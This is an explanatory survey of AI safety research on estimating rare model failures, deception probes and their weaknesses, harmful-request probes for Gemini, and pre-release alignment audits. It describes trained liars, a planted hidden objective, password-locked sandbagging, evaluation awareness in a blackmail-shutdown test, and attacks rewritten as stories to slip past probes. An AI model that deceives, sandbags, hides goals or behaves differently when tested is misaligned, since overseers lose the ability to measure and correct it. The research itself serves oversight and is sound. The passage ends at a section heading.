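Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and generated inputs by drawing each token independently from a specified distribution. For a chosen token, they asked how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion runs, ranged from about 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

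One group of methods used importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a failure happens only when a certain word appears, and the word appears in one input in a million. A tester can put the word in half the samples and give each resulting failure a weight of 10^−6/0.5 = 2 × 10^−6. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens likely to cause the rare output. One method treated the tokens separately, and another searched by changing an input step by step.

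The other group used activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's final activations or scores and uses it to calculate how often the rare output would occur. One of these methods split each final activation into two parts and treated the parts as independent. Pairing each first part with each second part from 65,536 runs gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, some of which may produce an output that never appeared in the real runs.

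Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both groups of methods did better than ordinary sampling. Activation extrapolation is closer to what ARC wants, because it can give a useful estimate without finding any failing inputs. But the versions tested used a crude description of the last layer and left out how the earlier layers produced it. Importance sampling could search for the right inputs, which were probably fairly easy to find in such small models.

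This advantage would disappear if nobody could find the inputs that cause failures. *Competing with sampling* considers a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A search for failures would have to factor the number, but an estimator would not if it could recognise the mechanism in the weights.

### Networks with random weights

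ARC has since made most of its progress on untrained networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares these networks to the "base case" of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimator as training changes the weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

The main method is cumulant propagation, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) develop in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It starts from a description of how the inputs are distributed and calculates a similar description of the activations at each layer in turn. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their weighted sum also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. After the ReLU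 replaces negative values with zero, the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The calculation gives this average without running the neuron on any input.

The neuron's output no longer follows a bell curve, so the next layer's inputs need a fuller description, which cumulants provide. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. For a network with *n* neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, tracking cumulants up to order *K* gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/*n*^*K*. Each additional order multiplies the computation required by roughly *n*.

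Wu and colleagues proved that, for small enough error targets, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

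They also tested rare events by estimating how often an output neuron's input would exceed 3 in a four-layer network. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would include such an event only about once in a hundred attempts. The method outperformed all the alternatives until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. This is direct evidence that an algorithm can estimate the probability of failures it has never observed, but the events tested were chance properties of random weights. A backdoor trained into a network could be much harder to detect from low-order cumulants.

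*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several mathematical problems. One is to estimate how often a random point satisfies many conditions at once, where each condition requires the point to be on a given side of a random plane that cuts space in half. Each condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails, so their product is 1 only when they all hold. The algorithm adds one condition at a time and approximates the product so far with a simple polynomial, whose average it can calculate exactly. Similar methods work for random logic formulas and for the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. None of these problems contains anything learned, so the estimator needs no explanation π.

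Apart from its work on the tiny AlgZoo networks, ARC has reported only partial progress on trained networks. It has studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the weights into that layer stay random and training changes only the weights out of it. ARC plans to explain this network with a set of tables describing the function it has learned. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, an estimator has time to add up the necessary terms by brute force. When ARC described this work, it was still looking for a faster method for less extreme widths.

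### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks from their weights. Contestants could use any method within a fixed amount of computation. The organisers said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

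The first phase did not support that expectation. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, or 2.1 million weights, and the budget was enough to run each network roughly 65,000 times.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by a participant who used a language model to help digest the reports, gives more detail. One team cut the error of ARC's third-order cumulant method by 77%, but the error was still about eight times that of running the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs. Another entry combined the approaches. It used a cumulant-style calculation at layer 9 to correct the average from its samples, which reduced the final error by about 18%.

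To help cumulant methods, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and 16.8 million weights. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and no final ranking seems to have appeared by early December.

The first-phase result raises a serious concern about depth, since large language models often have dozens of layers. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because the contest scored estimates of average outputs. Sampling measures averages well, but a method that estimates them best may still be useless for an event that never appears in its samples.

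### Is the principle true?

The matching sampling principle remains a conjecture, and nobody can settle it conclusively while "mechanistic" has no exact meaning. ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. They had also hoped to replace the word with a formal property. The squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/*N* after *N* samples, so adding up the errors for every *N* gives a multiple of

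1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …

which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always improve quickly enough to keep this sum finite. Researchers could then have asked AI systems to search for estimators with that property.

An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced on 4 December in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. ARC checked it with the proof checker Lean and now considers its main conjecture about finite error very likely false. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which Hilton and colleagues consider only slightly less likely as a result. But it removes the strongest hope of a simple formal substitute for "mechanistic". The substitute was already flawed, because methods that run a network on evenly spread inputs are not mechanistic but often have a finite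 sum too.

Another objection is that a trained network might have structure that no short explanation can capture. ARC answers that a network with far more structure than its own size would be an "outrageous coincidence". More generally, it assumes that whenever a simple estimate is badly wrong, there is a reason that someone could add to the explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned to play games without studying human ones. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with the random numbers used in training, describes the whole network. But the program would have to repeat the training to reproduce the weights, so it is far too slow to be a practical explanation. ARC suggests adding longer programs that run faster, but admits that it does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning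 structure into advice. It says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

A short explanation that accounts for a model's ordinary answers could be very accurate on average and still omit an important mechanism that operates once in a billion uses. ARC would need a way to make the explaining algorithm use some of its limited space for behaviour that hardly affects the model's training score.

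The method also needs a description of the inputs and a definition of failure. ARC proposes to learn about users' requests from samples, because training has not shaped the requests to fool examiners, as it may have shaped the model. ARC has done little concrete work on this. A model more capable than the failure detector might also deceive it. ARC hopes eventually to flag answers that look safe for an unusual reason, but has not worked out how.

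Finally, the true rate can be far higher than the estimate, because an estimate is not a bound. In the example with three conditions, suppose the other two hold one time in a thousand when the first does. The rate of catastrophes is then 10^−9, a billion times the estimate. A proof of a bound would have to rule this out. ARC accepts that heuristic arguments can fail in this way, but replies that the connection between the conditions must have a cause that a better explanation would include. Researchers can check such estimates for events common enough to measure, as Wu and colleagues did with about 17 billion runs per network, but no test could distinguish a rate of 10^−18 from one of 10^−15.

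Training a model to lower the estimate makes such errors more dangerous, because the training could find weights for which the estimate is too low instead of reducing the real failure rate. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate during such training, and hopes that watching the training will make one possible.

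## Measuring a detector that reads activations

A company that cannot prove or estimate how often its model will fail can still try to catch failures as they happen. It can use a probe, a small classifier that reads a single property from the model's activations, such as whether the model is lying or whether a user wants help with a crime. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

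Probes became popular in the late 2010s as a way to find out what information a layer contains, such as the length of a sentence. Barez and colleagues caution against reading too much into such a finding. But a detector can work even if the model never uses the information, as long as the detector's score keeps rising and falling with the behaviour it is meant to detect.

### Building a probe

Researchers first collect examples labelled deceptive or honest, run the model on them, and record the activations *h* at one layer, usually near the middle. They then look for a direction *w* that separates the two groups, and score each activation:

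score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The simplest choice of *w* is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. If these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *w* = (2, 0). With *b* = 0, the average deceptive activation scores 6 and the average honest one scores 2. A more common method, logistic regression, adjusts *w* and *b* until 1/(1 + e^−score) is as close as possible to 1 on the deceptive examples and 0 on the honest ones. Researchers often score a whole answer by averaging the scores of its tokens.

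The probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, researchers often run the probe on ordinary, honest answers and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed. They then use new data to measure the detection rate (the share of deceptive cases that raise an alarm) and the false positive rate (the share of honest cases that raise one). Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

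Many papers report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random deceptive case scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. A high AUROC can make a detector look better than it would be in use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on transcripts in which AI agents sometimes falsified their work. The AUROC was 0.979, but the probe detected only 56.8% of the falsified transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Even 1% per turn is a lot for an agent, because an honest task with 50 turns would have about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent.

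### Apollo Research's deception probes

In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Apollo trained the main probe on pairs of examples that contained the same true statement, one with an instruction to be honest and the other to be dishonest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe with logistic regression at layer 22 and set its threshold using 1,000 answers to everyday requests from Alpaca, a public dataset.

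Apollo reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers in role-play scenarios at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges an answer by the average of its token scores. When they set the threshold from these averages instead, detection fell to 73.2%.

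Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested a probe of this kind on two sorts of lies. For the first, they used prompts to get 31 open models to give wrong answers to trivia questions they could answer correctly. For the second, they trained 13 "model organisms", which are models given a bad trait so that researchers can study it. One treated the user as female. It chose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French and mentioned the user's gender in its written reasoning, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

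The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest cases that raise no alarm. On the prompted lies, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models. But on the trained liars, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe's scores therefore still contained some information about lying, but the threshold chosen on everyday requests was in the wrong place.

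A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", whatever the answer, did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on the trained liars. A language model that read the liars' written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases in which that reasoning revealed the liar's belief, so the comparison favoured the language model.

### What the probes had learned

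von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer an explanation for some of these failures. In Apollo's training pairs, the instruction is the only difference between an honest example and a dishonest one. A probe can separate them by detecting something about the instruction instead of deception.

The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther, and tested whether probes ranked the true answers above the false ones. They then placed both answers after the same role-play prompt, so that the probes could not use differences between prompts to identify the true answer. In a third test, honesty conflicted with obedience. The researchers told the model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction,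 above "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the role-play prompt | Honesty against obedience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Apollo, role-play stories | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Trained on 129,776 paired answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

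The figures are AUROCs, so a value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank the answers backwards. The four older probes seem to treat obeying an instruction as a sign of honesty. Some of the new probe's training examples had system prompts that required a false answer, which broke the link between obedience and honesty.

It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because the user receives the same false answer either way. They expect to find more confusions of this kind. On another model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for known confusions but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the role-play prompt.

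### Contests between lie detectors

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection, covers an unusually wide range of prompted and trained lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail when moved from one type of lie to another, especially when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

A contest in July 2026 used similar data. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) describes two tracks, one for detectors given only the conversation and one for detectors that could also read the model's internals. EleutherAI, a research group that entered both, reports that three standard probes had average AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57 on the harder of two public test sets. Across both sets, its own entry reached 0.926 without access to the internals and 0.945 with it, while the leading team reached roughly 0.95 and 0.97. The final rankings, however, depended on hidden data.

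EleutherAI's method relied mainly on a judge, a small language model that answered the question itself and then checked each claim in the tested model's reply. This works for lies about facts the judge knows. It would be much less useful against a model that knows more than the judge or misleads by leaving something out. EleutherAI also tested five linear probes on other data, and each ranked cases backwards on at least one dataset.

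Probes still have an advantage if the judge is untrustworthy. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) describes a model trained to judge transcripts accurately, except that it called a transcript safe when it had itself helped someone with a biological weapon. A linear probe has no goals, so it cannot collude with the model it monitors.

Training a whole model as a detector does not solve the problem of new types of lie either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on other types.

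### Spotting harmful requests

Probes have worked better at detecting harmful requests from users, perhaps because experts can label a request by reading it. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this task to test whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, which are tricks to get past a model's refusals. They tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Some of these requests only looked harmful, such as one that asked the model to list synonyms for words in a dangerous text.

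A plain linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new requests. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features did well on requests like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. A plain probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on the new requests, so the reconstructions had probably lost relevant information.

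The autoencoder did help in one way. The team used its features to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended with a bracket, and then removed these differences. Otherwise, the plain probe might have learned to detect brackets. After this and other disappointing results, the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not have won this test. He also argued that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody uses the direction it finds. On this view, the probe's success is evidence that activations are useful, but not that explanations are. Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so the large gap still counted against autoencoders.

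### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was long prompts. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 9 and each harmless token scores −1. The attack alone averages 9, but in a 900,000-token prompt of otherwise harmless code, the average is almost exactly −1.

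Using the highest-scoring token instead of the average fixes this but gives a long prompt many more chances to raise a false alarm. One probe of this kind caught every long attack and flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers settled on a probe that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. They compared it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, acting as a judge:

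| Error | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
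| Missed attacks rewritten as stories by an AI | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, trusting the probe when its score was very high or very low and sending the remaining 8% or so of prompts to Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

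Google has since used this work to deploy probes in Gemini. These probes remain vulnerable to determined attackers. A user who knows how to disguise a request as a story has a good chance of getting past them and can try again after a failure.

### When deception is rare

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, most of a detector's alarms can be false if deception is rare. Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and 1 conversation in 100,000 is deceptive. Ten million conversations then contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches 95 of them and raises 99,999 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real.

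In general, with detection rate *d*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of deceptive conversations, the share of alarms that are real is

*dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

If 1 in 10 conversations were deceptive, as might happen in a test designed to provoke lies, about 91% of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

A slower check, such as a language model that reads each flagged conversation, can follow the detector. Suppose it confirms 90% of the deceptive conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest ones.

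| | Conversations examined | Deceptive ones flagged | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 10,000,000 | 95 | 99,999 |
| Slower check on the probe's alarms | 100,094 | about 86 | about 1,000 |

About 1 in 13 of the remaining alarms is real. At ten minutes each, people could review them all in about 180 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 hours if they used the probe alone. The slower check has to read only 1% of the traffic, but adding it means missing nine more cases.

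This calculation must use the second check's error rate on conversations the probe has already flagged. That rate may be much higher than its rate on ordinary conversations, because something like a spy story might mislead both the probe and the check. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the honest conversations it received, 20,000 false alarms would remain, and only about 1 in 235 alarms would be real.

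The rates are also uncertain. When a threshold comes from 1,000 honest samples, as with Apollo's probe, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, or about 50,000 to 180,000 false alarms in ten million conversations. A company can easily narrow this range by collecting more honest samples, but deceptive examples are much harder to find. If a probe catches 95 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 89% to 98%, and that holds only if the 100 examples resemble the deception that will occur in use.

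### Why measured rates may not carry over

Nobody has a large set of trusted examples of a model strategically deceiving people for its own ends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) contrasts a stick insect, which fools predators without planning to, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the insect. To check, researchers would have to change the model's estimate of what the other person believes and see whether its behaviour changes. A detector that works on trained reflexes may not work on planned deception.

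Instructions make the labels doubtful in other ways. A model told to play a dishonest salesman may be acting out a fiction without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer might be sincere. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with all the background information, about 25% of the labels changed.

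Checking the model's beliefs directly is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To show that a statement is a lie, researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose. The lies that matter most may be harder to detect, and a high score on the test would not show that a detector can catch them.

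Even a detector trained on perfect labels can fail when conditions in use differ from those in training. The averaging probe for Gemini missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones. The developers could discover this because they knew how to make long attacks, but they could not have tested a change that nobody had thought of. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training a model against a lie detector can make the model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the conditions.

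### Where a probe is enough

A probe gives assurance only about cases like the labelled ones, but this can be enough to filter harmful requests. The developer can collect realistic examples, update the probe when users find new tricks, and send doubtful cases to a slower check. One missed request usually does limited damage, and other safeguards may still stop it.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one for detecting deception by the model itself. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a lie detector can be one of several tools for an audit, where even a moderate signal can help investigators decide where to look. The strong hope is that a detector can support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". They conclude that current methods are far from achieving this.

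How often a model deceives also matters. Suppose it lies in 100 conversations and the probe has only a 20% chance of catching each lie. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all 100 is 0.8^100, or about 1 in 5 billion. Even a poor probe could reveal that the model sometimes lies, given enough people to review its alarms. But if the probe cannot detect that kind of lie, it will miss all 100. And if the danger is a single act of sabotage by a model that otherwise behaves well, the probe gets only one chance to catch it, and the company would be relying on a detection rate that nobody has measured on real sabotage.

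## Auditing a model before release

Before releasing a model, a company can study it with tests, probes and other tools to look for bad behaviour or hidden aims. Researchers call this an alignment audit. Nobody knows what an audit of a real model should find, so auditors practise on models in which someone has planted a flaw. In these auditing games, the auditors are not told what the flaw is, and the people who planted it later check whether the auditors found it.

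### A planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran a game in which teams searched a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku for a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. One bias favoured recipes with chocolate, and another penalised advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor could notice the model's odd habits by talking to it, but to win, a team had to find the objective behind them, which was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly.

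Some interpretability tools could help an auditor succeed. But according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data, so the auditor needed that data. When researchers later gave the task to AI agents, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data.

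This makes the result less encouraging for real audits. Outside auditors may not have the training data, and a bad motive might come from very few documents or from none in particular.

### Models that hide what they can do

Auditors also need to know what a model can do, because developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a release needs. A model that hides its abilities in such tests is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to find which ones were sandbagging.

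Two of the models were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password they scored at least 10 percentage points higher, which confirmed that they had the ability. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give any of the five distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was. It also had to present evidence that a referee could follow.

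The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. It classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified two of the five models correctly overall. It would have got the same score by calling every model a sandbagger, and three out of five by calling every model harmless.

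Reading transcripts failed partly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger on many tests. But the double negatives also caused false alarms, and the blue team found the probes hard to calibrate and interpret, so it did not know when to trust them. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and several other methods but found no strong evidence that these would have changed the outcome.

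Training was the most effective method, and it doesn't require any explanation of the model. A single correct demonstration of a test question brought the sandbaggers up to full performance. Training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging.

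They also warn that a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to may be harder to unlock than one locked with a password. They had one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice game, so they could not estimate an error rate for any method.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can only answer a question that somebody thought to ask, and a person or another model has to work out what each autoencoder feature means. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in sentences instead. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

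1. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description *z*, up to about 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation *ĥ*.

Training tries to make the average of this error small:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, writing descriptions of an activation and becoming more likely to write the kind that led to good reconstructions.

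The researchers score the result by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the average squared distance is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on readable summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. To check for a code, they paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information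 was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked. This is good evidence for the explanation because it doesn't depend on the method that suggested it.

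In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone, which they could not have learned from the answer alone.

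### Invented explanations

The descriptions also contain false claims. When Opus 4.6 read the line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean history, named a source that the text never mentioned, though the source did fit the period.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved, so a high reconstruction score is not evidence that a description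 is accurate.

Anyone can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but there is no text to check for a claim that the model was trying to avoid suspicion. The verbalizer that writes these descriptions is a complete language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activation does not contain. A linear probe is much less able to add information in this way. Anthropic therefore uses the descriptions to suggest hypotheses and tries to confirm them by other means.

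Another limitation is that describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript produces about 5 million tokens of text. The researchers consider the method impractical for transcripts much longer than this. Auditors have to choose which parts to read.

To test whether the descriptions help an audit, the researchers gave an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, different sets of tools for investigating the model with the planted objective. Another model graded the agent's reports. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the reason for them. When agents had only the documents from the first stage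 of training, a simple search worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing.

An auditor could run the agent several times. If the attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. The benchmark's grader can check each report against the right answer, but a real auditor would have to pick the correct report out from about nine wrong ones.

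The choice of layer also helped the agents in the benchmark. The researchers read activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they read a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth they used for their main measurements on Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding would not know which layer to choose.

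### Does the model know it is being tested?

An audit is a poor guide to how a model behaves in use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but evaluation awareness can also remain unspoken. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and did not mention a test, but a description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

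Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. The measure was higher on tests than on real conversations, and it fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal signal for being tested and fell when they weakened it. These results are fairly good evidence that the measure tracks the model's awareness of being tested, but not that the percentages are correct.

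One reason for doubt is that the researchers counted a transcript as aware if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens indicated a test. If 1 description in 1,000 wrongly indicated a test, and these errors were independent, errors alone would cause about 5% of transcripts to count as aware. With 500 tokens, the figure would be 39%.

Anthropic used a verbalizer to read Claude Mythos Preview's activations just before each reply. It published the results in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it has undergone. The rates for the two models are not directly comparable because the methods and units differ.

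| Model and setting | Unit | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, test of destructive actions while coding | Transcript | 16% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | Problem | 26% |
| Opus 4.6, real conversations with users | Transcript | Under 1% |
| Mythos Preview, simulated audits | Reply | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| Mythos Preview, simulated audits | Conversation | About 29%, unspoken awareness only |
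| Mythos Preview, real coding sessions at Anthropic | Reply | 0.3% |

To find out whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it in an early version of Mythos Preview. The researchers found a direction *v* for it in the same way as for a simple probe, from prompts in which an agent either did or did not recognise a test, and subtracted a small amount of *v* at every layer:

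*h*′ = *h* − 0.1*v*

The researchers scaled *v* so that a strength of 1 matched the average size of an activation in the middle layer. A strength of 0.1 was about the most they could use before the model's output became abnormal. They also suppressed directions representing being monitored and behaving differently when observed, and used random directions as a control.

Suppressing Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested moderately increased its misbehaviour, mostly by making it more willing to help people with misuse. Its deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with this awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did normally. The increase means that the ordinary audit probably made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it would be in real situations. The experiment does not show how much safer, since subtracting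 one direction may leave the model other ways to recognise a test.

### What the features did in Mythos Preview

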